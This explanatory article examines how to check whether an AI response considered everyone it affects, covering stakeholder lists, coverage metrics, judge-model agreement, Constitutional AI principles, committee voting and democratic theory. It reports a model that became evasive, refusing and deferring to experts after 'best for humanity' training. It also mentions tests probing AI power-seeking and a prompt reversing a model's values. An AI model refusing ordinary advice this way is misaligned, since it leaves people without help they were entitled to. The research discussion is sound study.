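# Checking whether an AI response considered everyone it affects

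## What the check asks

A universal-benefit check tests whether an AI system's output, or the system as a whole, is good for everyone it affects. A language model answers the person who typed the question, but acting on the answer often affects other people. Some proposals for safe AI therefore have a checker, which may be a person, a committee or another AI model, judge the output on everyone's behalf. Nobody can measure "good for everyone" directly, so researchers measure proxies, which are things they can count or score instead, such as how many groups of people a response mentions. Whether a proxy is useful depends on what "good for everyone" means, which is hard to pin down even in a small case.

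Suppose a city asks an AI model whether to close two downtown blocks to cars and turn them into a pedestrian plaza. In *Narration-of-Thought*, Cooper and Velásquez (2026) list the people this would affect: merchants whose customers used to drive in, residents who lose street parking, delivery drivers, people with disabilities who depend on the kerb, pedestrians who gain the space, and emergency responders whose routes change. Delivery drivers, people with disabilities and emergency responders are easier to overlook than merchants and pedestrians. Cooper and Velásquez gave four models from three companies 100 everyday dilemmas, told them to think step by step, and examined their reasoning traces, the text a model produces while working towards its answer. Between 15% and 31% of the traces, depending on the model, named at most one party with a stake in the outcome.

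Cities that close streets soon find out whom they overlooked. When York extended its pedestrian streets, it removed about 40 parking spaces for holders of a Blue Badge, the British disabled parking permit. City of York Council replaced them with 40 bays at a car park and a shuttle taxi, then added 14 temporary bays elsewhere. Street designers routinely use an access audit to catch such effects. Transport Scotland defines the audit as covering emergency services, deliveries and pedestrians of every level of mobility. A model has no such routine unless someone writes one into its instructions.

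### The claim as a formula

Write $r$ for the response, $S(r)$ for the set of parties whose interests it may change, and $C(r,p)$ for "$r$ considered party $p$". A party can be a person, a group or another being. The claim that a response considered everyone it affects is then

$$\forall p \in S(r):\ C(r,p)$$

or in words: for every party $p$ in the set $S$ of those whom response $r$ affects, $r$ considered $p$. The checker starts with three unknowns: who is in $S$, what $C$ requires, and how $S$ shifts when the answer does.

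Nobody gives the checker the list $S$, and the choice of list can decide the result. In *West Dulwich Service Station Limited v London Borough of Lambeth*, a High Court judgment, Smith (2025) describes a London council's plan for a low traffic neighbourhood, a residential area with restrictions on motor traffic. In 2024 the council wrote to nine statutory consultees, including the emergency services and the road hauliers' association. Six did not reply and three had no issues with the plan. A year earlier the council had asked local residents and businesses about the proposals, and 67.5% of those who said how they felt about the proposals, or about the part they were commenting on, were unhappy or very unhappy. A checker who used the nine consultees as $S$ would have found no objections. People can also disagree about who counts as a stakeholder. *Thought Experiments for Conceptual Work*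 (2026) writes rival definitions of "stakeholder" as logical formulas and tests them on awkward cases, such as the owner of a for-profit prison.

"Considered" has no agreed test. Local Government Lawyer's *Court of Appeal rejects public sector equality duty challenge* describes a 2022 case about three earlier schemes in the same borough. English law requires a council to have "due regard" to equality when it makes such decisions. Sofia Sheakh, who is severely disabled and depends on her car, argued that the council had overlooked the longer journeys the schemes would cause. The judges agreed that the council "did not grapple with" this point but held that it had still shown due regard, partly because the schemes were experiments meant to reveal such effects. A checker whose scoring guide required a discussion of journey times for disabled drivers would have marked the same decision as a fail.

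The last unknown is the reason for writing $S(r)$ rather than $S$. If the model recommends a total closure, every disabled driver who used to park there loses a space. If it instead recommends something like the arrangement in Lichfield District Council's *Blue badge holders, delivery drivers and permit holders*, Blue Badge holders can drive through the pedestrian zone to bays on one street after giving their details over an intercom. Those drivers keep their access, but badge holders who cannot use an intercom become a new affected party, for whom the council gives an email address. Being unable to use an intercom would not matter under a total closure or on an open street. The affected area also depends on the recommendation. Sheakh lived a short distance outside the nearest zone and complained about the traffic that the scheme pushed onto other roads. A checker therefore cannot use the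 same list for every answer to the question.

### Refuting the claim and proving it

To refute the claim, a critic needs one counterexample:

$$\exists p \in S(r):\ \neg C(r,p)$$

Cooper and Velásquez offer their six parties as an illustration and do not call the list complete. It omits cyclists, whose safety Smith mentions among the benefits that supporters claim for low traffic schemes. It also omits taxi drivers and the households on whichever streets receive the diverted cars. A checker could think of each of these in a minute and still not know how many others remain.

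No finite search of this kind proves the claim. A checker who goes down a list and finds every entry in the response has shown that the response considered everyone on the list. To conclude that it considered everyone in $S$, the checker must also know that the list is complete, and going down the list can't show that. The difficulty comes more from not knowing where $S$ ends than from having to check every member. If a decision affected only the five members of a committee, and everybody agreed on that, checking the response for each of the five would prove the claim, given an agreed test for "considered".

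To refute the claim that a response considered everyone, a critic has to show that some party stands to gain or lose and that the response ignored it, and the city may dispute either point. A search that finds no such party still makes a large omission less likely, especially when the searchers know different things about the street.

If the city asks a factual question, such as how many parking spaces the two blocks contain, a clerk can count the spaces and use the total as an answer key to decide whether a response is right or wrong. *EthicsMH* (2025), a pilot set of test cases on ethical reasoning in mental health care, treats accuracy and similar scores as insufficient where omissions and attention to stakeholders matter. Its cases include expected reasoning and the viewpoints of several parties, so a researcher can see which perspectives a model leaves out. These viewpoints provide a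 reference list, which is a list of affected parties that a checker compares a response against. The list works somewhat like an answer key, but only for the smaller question of whether the response covers the parties on it.

### Named, weighed, better off

People who say that a response "considered everyone" may mean that it named the parties, weighed their interests, or left them better off. Suppose the model answers: "Close the blocks. Pedestrians gain a safe place to walk, which outweighs the longer drive for some shoppers. Merchants should win back in foot traffic what they lose in parking. Deliveries can use the side streets."

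| Party | Named? | Interests weighed? | Better off? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrians | Yes | Yes | Probably |
| Merchants | Yes | Yes | Unknown until the shops have traded for a while |
| Delivery drivers | Yes | No | Probably not |
| Cyclists | No | No | Probably, if they may ride through |
| Ambulance crews | No | No | Depends on the barriers |

The response mentions the delivery drivers but doesn't weigh their interests. That would require considering something like how far a driver must push a loaded trolley from the side street, and counting that against the closure. Reading the response can't establish whether the drivers end up worse off, because that depends on what happens on the street after the closure. The cyclists' row shows the opposite case, in which the response never mentions them but may still make their ride safer.

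It is also easy to get a model to name the parties affected. Cooper and Velásquez changed only each model's standing instructions, telling it to list the stakeholders and what each had at stake, follow the consequences and state its uncertainties before deciding. The share of traces naming at most one party fell to 1.2% or less on all four models, and the outputs grew to as much as seven times their former length. A longer list may well lead to a better decision, but the experiment measured the text, not anyone's welfare. In a second experiment, AI agents played three parties to a dispute, and all three accepted a compromise written by a fourth model in 78 of the 82 debates that reached a final vote. Cooper and Velásquez warn that "procedural multistakeholder convergence is not stakeholder consent".

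English courts distinguish between considering people and benefiting them. According to 11KBW, a set of barristers' chambers, the Sheakh ruling confirms that the equality duty requires no particular result, though it does imply reasonable enquiry. A council can satisfy the duty and still leave some disabled drivers worse off. The West Dulwich scheme failed on consideration because the judge found that the council had wrongly ignored a 53-page dossier from local objectors, as the BBC's *Low-traffic neighbourhood unlawful* reports. The court later ordered the scheme's removal, but the BBC's *Lambeth LTN to be removed immediately, court rules* notes that the ruling did not concern the scheme's effectiveness or impact, which leaves open whether it benefited most people.

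A tick beside a single group, such as "disabled people", can also cover people with opposite interests. Legal Action Group's title *Some disabled people will benefit from low traffic neighbourhoods* continues "and some will not". On the two downtown blocks, a wheelchair user who lives around the corner may gain a car-free street, while a visitor who cannot manage the distance from the nearest parking bay can no longer get to it.

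### Terms for measuring a response

Most of the research on such checks uses a small set of measurement terms.

A judge model is a language model that grades another model's output. It takes the plaza response and a question such as "Does this say how ambulances will get through?" and returns yes or no. The questions come from a rubric, a scoring guide that lists yes-or-no requirements called criteria. A rubric for the plaza might require that the response mention kerb access for disabled visitors, say where delivery vans will stop, and explain how ambulances pass the barriers. The response above meets the delivery criterion and fails the other two. Some rubrics also include counts, such as the number of distinct parties in each trace, which Cooper and Velásquez had their judge models report.

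Coverage is the share of the reference list that a response takes into account. Validity is the share of the parties named in a response that really belong there. With $L$ for the reference list and $N$ for the parties that the response names, and with a mention standing in for being taken into account,

$$\text{coverage} = \frac{|N \cap L|}{|L|}, \qquad \text{validity} = \frac{|N \cap S(r)|}{|N|}$$

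Let $L$ be the six parties from the start of this section. Suppose a response names merchants, pedestrians, delivery drivers, cyclists and tram passengers, but the city has no trams. Three of the six parties in $L$ appear, so coverage is 50%. The closure affects four of the five named parties, so validity is 80%. A checker who tested validity against $L$ would get 60%, because $L$ omits cyclists, and would wrongly penalize the response for including them. To measure validity, a checker therefore has to judge whether each named party is affected. The coverage score can be no more reliable than the list.

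Even counting the groups a response mentions takes care. *Capability Is Not Propensity* (2026), a study of AI agents in civic settings, uses fixed sets of keywords for four stakeholder groups in each scenario and counts how many of the groups appear in the output. The paper calls this a coarse proxy because it can miss paraphrases and count shallow mentions. A search for "disabled" would miss "people who cannot walk far" but give full credit to "disabled visitors will adapt".

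Agreement between graders shows whether a criterion means the same thing to two people or two judge models. The raw percentage of matching answers flatters them, because two graders who toss coins still match half the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of responses on which the graders agree, and $p_e$ is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each says yes. A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement, and 0 is agreement no better than chance. Say two graders read 100 responses and decide whether each deals with ambulance access. They both say yes to 40, both say no to 40, and disagree on the other 20, with each grader saying yes to 10 of those. Then $p_o = 0.8$, $p_e = 0.5$ and $\kappa = 0.6$.

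Kappa is unreliable when nearly every answer is the same. If two graders both say yes to 96 of 100 responses and each says yes alone to two more, they agree 96% of the time, but chance agreement $p_e$ is 0.9608 and kappa is about −0.02. Cooper and Velásquez had this problem when they compared two judges on responses written under improved instructions. In six of eight comparisons, the judges gave the same label at least 99.8% of the time, and kappa was exactly 0 or 1, which was uninformative. A checker should see the raw percentage agreement and the share of yes answers alongside any kappa.

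Researchers often measure agreement on counts with a weighted kappa, which penalizes a disagreement between two parties and nine more than one between four and five. Two judge models counting stakeholders in 3,726 traces reached a weighted kappa of 0.722, conventionally a good score, but gave exactly the same number only 55.7% of the time. That is enough agreement to compare averages over many responses, but weak support for failing one response because it named four parties when the rubric required five. Two judges that both report five may also have counted different parties, and if both leave out cyclists, their agreement doesn't reveal the omission.

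## Asking for a single verdict on benefit to everyone

The simplest universal-benefit check is to show a checker the response, ask whether it is good for everyone it affects, and accept the answer, with no reference list or rubric. For the pedestrian plaza, the city would paste in the model's recommendation and get back a yes or a no. Researchers at the AI company Anthropic built a training method around a similar question in 2023. More recently, an attorney and management consultant proposed that a committee vote on such a question before any high-risk AI system goes on the market.

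### Training a model on "best for humanity"

In *Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI*, Kundu, Bai and colleagues (2023) asked whether a language model could learn to behave well from one broad instruction, roughly "do what's best for humanity". They started from Constitutional AI, a method in which a model, instead of people, grades responses according to a list of written principles called the constitution.

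The researchers had a language model write 97,706 questions meant to draw out troubling traits in an AI, such as a stated desire for power. Another model wrote two responses to each question. A judge model then saw the question, the two responses marked A and B, and one principle drawn at random from a list of nine. The prompt ended with "The answer is:", and the researchers recorded the probabilities $P(A)$ and $P(B)$ that the judge model assigned to the two letters. They turned these into a target:

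$$t_A = \frac{P(A)}{P(A)+P(B)}$$

If the judge model gives A a probability of 0.6 and B a probability of 0.2, the target for A is 0.75. The researchers used these targets to train a preference model, which reads a question and a response and returns a score. Training pushes the scores $s_A$ and $s_B$ towards values that satisfy

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-(s_A-s_B)}} = t_A$$

so a target of 0.75 calls for a gap of about 1.1 between the scores. Finally, the team trained chat models by reinforcement learning, which shifts a model towards outputs that earn higher scores.

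All nine principles treat humanity as a single group. Under one, the judge model picks the response that "someone who deeply loves humanity" would prefer. Three are about whether the AI puts humanity's good ahead of its own interests, and several are about which response is less of a threat or risk to humanity. Merchants and delivery drivers both belong to humanity, so these principles don't help a judge model when a response benefits one group and harms the other. The judge model must also prefer one response, even if both plans for the plaza would block the ambulances.

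To test the preference models, Kundu and colleagues used nine sets of about 1,000 questions, most with one risky and one harmless answer. They compared the general principles with specific ones written against five traits, with four principles for each trait. In one comparison, where only the principles differed, the specific ones did slightly better on average. The general ones nearly matched them on some traits but did poorly on statements in which an AI insists on its own identity. With the general principles, the model picked the harmless answer to these just under 60% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. The general principles were effective on these traits only in the largest model, which had 175 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts).

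The best result for the broad question came from a different test, which used 500 pairs of responses where four crowdworkers had agreed on which was less harmful. The largest general preference model, which had been given no examples of ordinary harmful content, picked the crowdworkers' choice more often than a model of the same size trained on human judgments of helpfulness and harm.

A chat model trained by reinforcement learning on only the "best for humanity" scores became evasive after about 250 training steps and began telling people to consult human experts. Crowdworkers, who had been told to mark down evasive answers when both answers were harmless, came to rate it lower on harmlessness. It was still the least harmful of the three models the team compared, according to an automated score. A checker that looked only for harm would likewise pass a refusal to advise the city about the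 plaza, because the refusal wouldn't hurt any driver. The team fixed the problem by adding an equal number of human judgments about helpfulness. Crowdworkers rated the resulting model nearly as harmless as one trained on principles about specific harms.

These tests measured what models say about power and survival and whether people found their answers harmful, but not whether a response took account of people outside the conversation. Kundu and colleagues also call it a "potentially huge problem" that the method leaves the AI to decide what "good for humanity" means. They expect the interpretation to depend on culture, language and era, and they don't know whether the broad instruction reduces unfairness towards particular groups or perpetuates it.

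### Later tests of broad principles

Two studies from 2025 compared broad principles with narrower ones. In *C3AI*, Kyrychenko, Zhou and colleagues (2025) trained a small language model on a constitution of 58 principles and checked which principles it followed. The trained model and the original each answered 300 user queries. For every principle, a judge model picked the response that fitted it better, so a 50% win rate for the trained model would mean training had made no difference.

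The trained model won 62.7% of the comparisons on choosing the response that is "least threatening or aggressive", but only 24.7% on putting the good of humanity above the assistant's own interests. The judge model thus rated responses as fitting the humanity principle worse after training on a constitution that included it. Kyrychenko and colleagues suggest that models follow specific prohibitions more easily than abstract aims. One exception is avoiding racist, sexist and discriminatory responses, where the trained model won only 34.7%. The score on humanity may also be low because few of the queries are likely to set an assistant's interests against humanity's.

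The same researchers tested principles as instructions to a checker. They had a model choose between two responses using each of 185 principles, and its choices matched people's 57.8% of the time on average, not far above the 50% expected from guessing. Principles about ethics, freedoms and rights did better than those about neutrality and caution, the reverse of what the researchers found after training. A broad principle may therefore be more useful for choosing between finished responses than for training a model to write them.

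In the second study, *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety*, Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues (2025) tested rules for robots. They used hospital injury reports to generate everyday scenes, then asked models whether an instruction, such as slicing carrots on a mandoline without the guard, was undesirable or whether it violated a constitution. The scores measure how often a model's answer matched the human label.

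| Instructions given to the model | Gemini 1.5 Pro | GPT-4 Turbo |
|---|---|---|
| No constitution | 89.7% | 90.6% |
| "Best for humanity" | 91.1% | 91.3% |
| Best constitution generated from data | 94.7% | 93.2% |

The broad principle added about a point, and the generated rules added somewhat more. The set contains 319 instructions, so the largest gap between the two is at most eleven answers.

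The constitutions differed more clearly in a second test, in which Sermanet and colleagues told the model to treat good as bad and bad as good while still obeying its constitution strictly. On the whole benchmark, an amended version of "best for humanity" fell from 86.2% under normal conditions to 65.4%. The best long constitution, with 128 amended rules, fell only from 87.7% to 80.9%. Reversing a model's values changes the meaning of "best for humanity" but not of a rule such as "do not exit the fenced area". A checker that asks a broad question therefore relies mostly on the judge model's own idea of what is good.

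Developers' published rules for their models combine broad aims with specific instructions. The 58 principles that Kyrychenko and colleagues tested came from an earlier Anthropic constitution. Some concern people outside the conversation, such as those favoring the response that reveals the least private information about others. In its January 2026 constitution, Anthropic compares its model Claude to a contractor who builds what clients want but follows the safety codes that protect other people, and asks Claude to weigh things like how severe a harm is and how many people it would reach. The 2025 versions of OpenAI's Model Spec include specific rules on other people's privacy and on creators' rights. Neither company lists the affected parties for each request or provides a formula for weighing one party's loss against another's gain.

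### A committee that votes on the whole system

*The Universal Benefit Ethic (UBE)* (Wood, 2026) proposes that an independent committee of people decide whether an AI system is a net benefit to everyone it materially affects. A majority vote means yes, and anything less means no. Charles Cresson Wood, the consultant mentioned above, published the proposal in the January–February issue of the *ISSA Journal*, a magazine for information security professionals.

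The rule would apply to systems that the European Union's AI Act classes as high-risk. The committee would vote before a system's public release, after a major increase in computing power or a significant new capability, and at least once a year. It would have at least five members, none of them employed by the provider, invested in it or otherwise materially tied to it. The provider's independent auditor would appoint them. Members would review the provider's own risk assessment and investigate further where they saw a need.

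Wood says much less about how the committee would find the groups. His model policy covers "every group of stakeholders who are known to be materially affected", now and in the foreseeable future. He gives examples, including employees, customers, the general public, regulators, insurers, business partners and competitors, but no procedure for drawing up the list. He expects methods to vary with the technology and the industry. Because the policy covers only known groups, it doesn't require anyone to assess a group that neither the provider nor the committee has thought of. Including competitors, on the other hand, makes the policy too broad. Read literally, it would reject a medical system that helps patients if it takes customers from a rival firm.

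The standard shifts within the article. The model policy requires a net benefit to every affected group. Elsewhere Wood writes of a net benefit to all involved parties, which could mean a favorable total, and near the end he asks for no material harm to any stakeholder. A system that brings large gains to most groups and a small loss to one would fail the first test. It would pass the second if "all" means everyone together, and whether it passes the third depends on what counts as material. Even when every group has a net benefit, some members of a group can lose. If nine members each gain 2 units of welfare and the tenth loses 8, the group still gains 10 units overall.

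Wood expects a second independent committee could reliably replicate the first one's result. He reports no trial of the procedure, so there is no evidence yet on how often two committees would agree. The committee also votes on a system, not on its individual outputs. It might approve a planning assistant because it helps most cities make better decisions, and the assistant might still leave out the ambulances when someone asks about two downtown blocks.

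### Four rules for combining gains and losses

Two careful assessors can agree on every fact about a plan and still give opposite verdicts, because "good for everyone" can stand for several rules. Suppose option A closes the two blocks completely, and option B is a smaller scheme that keeps the disabled parking bays. Compared with leaving the street as it is, they change the welfare of three groups as follows:

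| | Pedestrians | Merchants | Disabled visitors | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Option A | +5 | +5 | −1 | +9 |
| Option B | +1 | +1 | +1 | +3 |

Under the rule that **no one may be made worse off**, Option A fails because disabled visitors lose, and Option B passes. This rule is close to the ordinary meaning of "benefits everyone", and it doesn't require comparing a merchant's gain with a visitor's loss. But even a slight loss to one group is enough to fail an option. The result also depends on the starting point. If the city had already built A, switching to B would change the three groups' welfare by −4, −4 and +2, so B would fail.

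Under the **greatest total** rule, option A wins by 9 to 3. The rule assumes that one unit of welfare means the same amount for each group, which is hard to establish. The result also depends on whether the figures describe whole groups or typical members. If they are per person, and there are 100 pedestrians, 100 merchants and 1,000 disabled visitors, option A totals 500 + 500 − 1,000 = 0 and option B totals 1,200. Sermanet and colleagues similarly warn that giving a robot constitution a goal such as maximizing the benefit to humanity may lead to unnecessary harm to individuals.

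**Best outcome for the worst off.** Under this rule, option B wins if all three groups start at the same level, because its lowest result is +1 and A's is −1. But the table doesn't show where the groups start. Suppose pedestrians and merchants start at 2 and disabled visitors at 20. Option A leaves the groups at 7, 7 and 19, and option B leaves them at 3, 3 and 21. Option A now wins because the worst-off groups end up at 7 instead of 3. A checker applying this rule therefore needs to know each group's starting level and how much the plan would change it.

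**Justifiability to each person.** The philosopher T. M. Scanlon holds that an act is wrong if every set of principles permitting it is one that someone could reasonably reject. A checker using this idea compares individual complaints instead of adding them up. If the table shows changes for one typical member of each group, a disabled visitor would be 2 units worse off under A than under B, and a pedestrian would be 4 units worse off under B than under A. If only the size of a complaint mattered, the pedestrian's would be stronger, which would favor A. But Scanlon also counts other reasons, so a visitor who can no longer reach a clinic may have a stronger objection than a pedestrian who misses out on a pleasant walk, regardless of the numbers.

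The difference between this rule and the greatest-total rule is clearer when many people each gain a little. Suppose a plan gives 100 people +1 each and one person -20. The total is +80, so the plan ranks above doing nothing under the greatest-total rule. But a checker that compares individual complaints would probably reject the plan, because the strongest complaint against it is worth 20 and the strongest complaint against doing nothing is worth 1.

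A bare verdict can also hide a better third option. If pedestrians and merchants could each give the disabled visitors 1 unit of their gain under option A, the changes would become +4, +4 and +1. No group would do worse than under B, and two would do much better. York tried something like this when it replaced the Blue Badge spaces it had removed, although a bay farther away may not make up for the one a driver lost. If the verdict on option A is only "no", without the disabled visitors given as the reason, the city gets no hint that compensation might solve the problem.

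### How a majority can contradict itself

A committee that has chosen a rule still has to decide how to vote. Suppose three assessors agree that a system affects just two groups and that it passes only if it benefits both.

| | Does the first group benefit? | Does the second group benefit? | Do both benefit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assessor 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Assessor 2 | Yes | No | No |
| Assessor 3 | No | Yes | No |
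| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each assessor is consistent, yet a majority finds that the first group benefits, a majority finds that the second does, and a majority denies that both do. The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit proved in 2002 that no procedure, including majority voting, can accept every consistent set of individual judgments, treat all assessors alike, treat all questions alike, and always produce complete and consistent collective judgments.

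Wood's five-member committee could contradict itself more sharply. Suppose a system affects five groups, and each assessor believes it harms a different one and benefits the rest. The committee would find, by four votes to one, that each group benefits, but all five assessors would vote no on whether the system benefits every group. The opposite conflict can't happen under majority rule, because a majority that says every group benefits must also say so about each group separately. Voting once on the whole system is therefore always at least as strict as voting group by group.

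When a system affects many groups, voting on the whole system can give a very different result from voting on each group. Suppose a system really does benefit all 20 groups it affects, and each of five assessors judges any one group correctly 95% of the time, with independent mistakes. An assessor judges all 20 groups correctly with probability $0.95^{20}$, or about 36%, so the chance that at least three of the five vote yes on the whole system is about 25%. If the committee instead votes on each group separately and passes the system when a majority finds a benefit for every group, the chance of a pass is about 98%.

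The stricter vote gives some protection in return. If the system harms one of the 20 groups, the single vote wrongly passes it about once in 15,000 cases, compared with about once in 900 for the group-by-group vote. Both figures are probably too optimistic for a real committee, because assessors who all start from the provider's risk assessment are likely to miss the same things. A committee needs to choose its procedure before it votes, since members who see the individual judgments first could pick the procedure that gives the result they want. The same choice between procedures arises when a checker takes the majority answer of several judge models.

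### Speed, and what the answer leaves out

Single verdicts are easy to collect in large numbers from a model. Kyrychenko and colleagues collected 333,000 choices between pairs of responses from one small model, which would have been a lot of work for human graders. A broad question can also cover situations that no rule-writer foresaw, while detailed rules have their own problems. When Sermanet and colleagues gave a model a constitution with a rule about fragile items, it objected to cutting a banana. Their best-scoring constitution ran to about 300,000 characters, which they consider very long for people to read and analyze.

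The broad question also works without a reference list. A good checker might identify the households on the streets that receive the diverted traffic, even if nobody told it to look for them. This makes a single verdict reasonable for sorting many drafts when a mistake does little harm and someone will look more closely at the drafts that pass.

A yes doesn't show whether the checker thought of those households. The checker may have considered every group and found that all of them gained, or it may have considered only the pedestrians. Two checkers that both say yes may have applied different rules to different groups. A no is also hard to use, because the city can't tell from it whether to move a bollard or drop the plan. A resident who disagrees with either answer has no specific finding to challenge.

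Caputo (2026), in *Alignment as Jurisprudence*, compares AI models to judges and points out that judges give reasons for their decisions, which later decision-makers can use. A critic of the Sheakh ruling can read why the judges excused the council's omission and argue with their reasons, whereas a one-word ruling in the council's favor would have hidden the omission.

A checker can also ask a model for reasons. Sermanet and colleagues had their model give a reason for its answer, suggest a fix for any violation and cite the relevant part of the constitution. In a test of seven dangerous driving situations, the model without a constitution answered five correctly, and six when prompted for this kind of reasoning. One more correct answer is too little evidence to show that the prompt helps. Written reasons may not describe what produced the answer, but they give a reader claims to check. Citations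 help less when the constitution is a single line, because they all point to that line.

A usable record for the plaza could be a short list of the groups the checker considered, the expected effect on each compared with leaving the street open, and the rule used to reach a verdict from those effects. An entry might read, "Disabled visitors: lose nearby parking, worse off; plan passes on total benefit." A disabled driver could then dispute the size of the loss or object to the rule, and a taxi driver could see that the record leaves out taxis.

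## Deciding who counts as affected

A taxi driver who finds no entry for taxis in the city's record can ask the city to add one. The owner of a car park three streets away, who expects to earn more if the two blocks close, can also ask for an entry, as can a motorists' group in another city that opposes pedestrian streets on principle. To treat these requests consistently, the city needs a rule for who belongs on the reference list, and it should choose the rule before it knows which groups would cause the plan to fail. Management scholars have written such rules to help managers decide whom to deal with, and democratic theorists have done so to work out who should get a vote.

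### Stakeholders in management theory

R. Edward Freeman brought the word "stakeholder" into the study of corporate strategy in 1984. *Thought Experiments for Conceptual Work* describes a wide and a narrow definition in the theory that grew from his work. In the wide sense, a stakeholder is anyone who can affect or is affected by an organization's pursuit of its purpose. In the narrow sense, a stakeholder is anyone whose support the organization needs to exist.

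Ronald Mitchell, Bradley Agle and Donna Wood proposed a finer sorting in 1997. They looked for three attributes: power over the organization, legitimacy (a proper claim on it) and urgency (a claim that can't wait). Anyone with at least one attribute is a stakeholder, and the attributes together give a ranking. Applied to the street closure, the definitions might come out like this:

| Party | Wide definition | Narrow definition | Attributes |
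|---|---|---|---|
| Merchants' association | In | In, if the plan needs its backing | Power, legitimacy, urgency |
| Disabled visitor about to lose a parking bay | In | Out | Legitimacy, urgency |
| Self-employed delivery driver | In | Out | Legitimacy, perhaps urgency |
| Motorists' group in another city | In, because it can fund a lawsuit | Out | Power |

The motorists' group counts under the wide definition only because it can affect the plan. A manager needs to know about such groups, but someone checking for universal benefit can ignore them, since they have little to gain or lose from the closure. The narrow definition excludes the disabled visitor because the plaza can open without her support.

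Mitchell, Agle and Wood included power because they wanted to explain which groups managers pay attention to. If a checker used power as a cut-off, the motorists' group would count as affected and the disabled visitor would not. Such mistakes tend to hurt the people with most to lose. A merchant with savings and a lawyer can fight the plan or move his shop, so the resources that give him influence also limit his losses. A visitor with no other way to reach a clinic has no such influence or protection from loss.

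People with an urgent claim but no power or legitimacy count for least. Mitchell, Agle and Wood call them "mosquitoes buzzing in the ears". That may be fair to the researcher with a paper deadline in *Thought Experiments for Conceptual Work*. But it would be a poor way to treat people who sleep in the shop doorways on the two blocks, if their claim lacks legitimacy only because officials don't recognize it.

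### A vote, or a place on the list

Democratic theorists start from how a decision affects people instead of how much influence they have. Under the all-affected principle, everyone whom a decision affects should be able to influence it (Fung and Gray, 2024, *The All-Affected Principle*). The political scientist Robert Dahl gave the principle its modern wording in 1970, but a related legal maxim, that what touches all must be approved by all, is older. According to the Finnish article *Vaikutusperiaate ja demokratia*, medieval lawyers first applied the maxim to bodies such as guilds and monasteries, and "all" usually meant very few people. For example, an English king was thought to have satisfied the maxim if he had consulted his barons.

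The principle often conflicts with borders. In *The Democratic Boundary Problem Reconsidered*, Arrhenius gives the example of Stockholm's local referendum on congestion charges, in which only city residents could vote. Many people argued that suburban commuters should have had a vote too. He also describes Barsebäck, a nuclear plant on the Swedish coast. All of Copenhagen lay within 40 kilometres of it, but the Danes had hardly any democratic influence over its location or operation. A city that lists only its own residents as affected by the plaza would leave out everyone who drives in.

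A universal-benefit check requires less than the all-affected principle. *Vaikutusperiaate ja demokratia* records the philosopher Simo Kyllönen's suggestion that decision makers should take into account everyone whose legitimate interests a decision affects. The article calls this plausible but sets it aside, because an enlightened despot could do it without letting anyone else decide. A checker that reads a response on everyone's behalf is in much the same position, so the reference list can include small children even though nobody proposes to give them a vote.

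### Why the list keeps growing

Arrhenius counts people as relevantly affected if the possible outcomes of a choice would leave them better or worse off than one another, on some agreed index of what matters. Write $O$ for the set of options and $v_p(o)$ for how well off party $p$ would be under option $o$. Then the affected parties are

$$S(O) = \{\,p : \max_{o \in O} v_p(o) - \min_{o \in O} v_p(o) > 0\,\}$$

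Who counts as affected depends on the options, not on which one the response recommends. If the city names its options in advance, including leaving the street as it is, a checker can draw up one list for every response and needs to extend it only when a response proposes something new.

Deciding what goes into $O$ is difficult. The philosopher Robert Goodin raised this problem in *Enfranchising All Affected Interests, and Its Alternatives* (2007), and *Democracy and the All-Affected Principle* (Lagerspetz, 2015) explains the argument with an example. In it, one decision would change only A's situation, and the alternative would change only B's. If only the people whom the decision actually affects may take part, A alone should decide in the first case and B alone in the second, but nobody knows which case applies until the decision has been made. So both should take part, because either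 outcome is possible.

But the same reasoning applies to options that nobody has put on the agenda. Suppose paving the two blocks costs $2 million. The city could instead spend the money on buses or a school roof, or give it to a clinic abroad, so bus passengers, pupils and foreign patients all have something at stake. Because any dollar or hour has other uses, $S(O)$ grows to include nearly everyone. Goodin accepts this and concludes that, in principle, nearly everyone on Earth should have a vote on nearly every decision, wherever it is made.

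Goodin also thinks it does no harm to include too many people. If a million unaffected people vote alongside a thousand affected ones, he argues, the million will vote at random and cancel out. But random votes cancel only roughly. With a million of them, the gap between yes and no is typically around 1,000, so a thousand affected people who all vote the same way would win only about 84% of the time. Lagerspetz's more basic objection is that real voters follow trivial interests, mistakes and prejudices, which leaves the affected minority dependent on the majority's preferences.

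A long reference list causes a similar problem. Suppose a checker lists six parties with a lot at stake in the plaza and fourteen with almost nothing. A response that considers only the six has 30% coverage, while one that considers the fourteen and just two of the six has 80%.

### Attempts to limit it

One reply is to count only the people whom the decision actually affects. *Constituting the polity, constituting the demos* (2012) defends this version against Goodin's charge of incoherence. The version is better suited to a checker than to the organizer of a vote, because the checker already has a recommendation to look at. But if the model recommends leaving the street open to traffic, nobody's situation changes, so the list of affected people is empty and the response passes without mentioning the pedestrians who miss out on a plaza.

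Lagerspetz's fuller version of the principle covers competent adults whose interests the decision is *likely* to affect *significantly*. This excludes people with only a remote chance of being affected, such as the patients abroad, but it can also exclude people who together face a serious risk. Suppose each of 2,000 residents has a 1 in 1,000 chance per year of needing an ambulance that the new barriers would delay. No single resident is likely to suffer a delay, but the chance that at least one will is about 86% a year. A checker that tests likelihood person by person would leave all 2,000 off the list of affected people.

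Other theorists look at power instead of effects. Under the all-subjected principle, everyone whom a law binds should take part, though stricter versions include only those whom the state can also coerce. Vuko Andrić and Ludvig Beckman defend versions of it in Bowman's collection *Studies on the Democratic Boundary Problem* (2022), where Goodin and Arrhenius jointly argue against it. Arrhenius doubts that it keeps the group small. Sweden's seat belt law binds him even if he never travels in a car, because he would be liable if he rode in one without a belt. By the same reasoning, South African law binds everyone on Earth, since anyone who went there and broke it could face prosecution.

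The all-subjected principle, which counts only the people a decision binds, is an even worse fit for a universal-benefit check. A traffic order binds drivers but not the households on the streets that receive the diverted cars, who have to live with the noise. A language model's advice binds nobody, so the list of affected people for a typical response would be empty.

Arrhenius himself replies that the all-affected principle is an ideal, not a procedure. Utilitarians want to maximize total well-being, but they don't calculate it before every action. They follow rules of thumb and judge the rules by their results. A checker could likewise accept that nearly everyone is affected in principle and still work from a short list. Lagerspetz objects that we can't tell from the ideal which short list is best. If a decision can't include all humanity, it doesn't follow that a nation is the next best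 group, or even that it is better than a town. So a checker can't assume that adding names always brings its list closer to the ideal.
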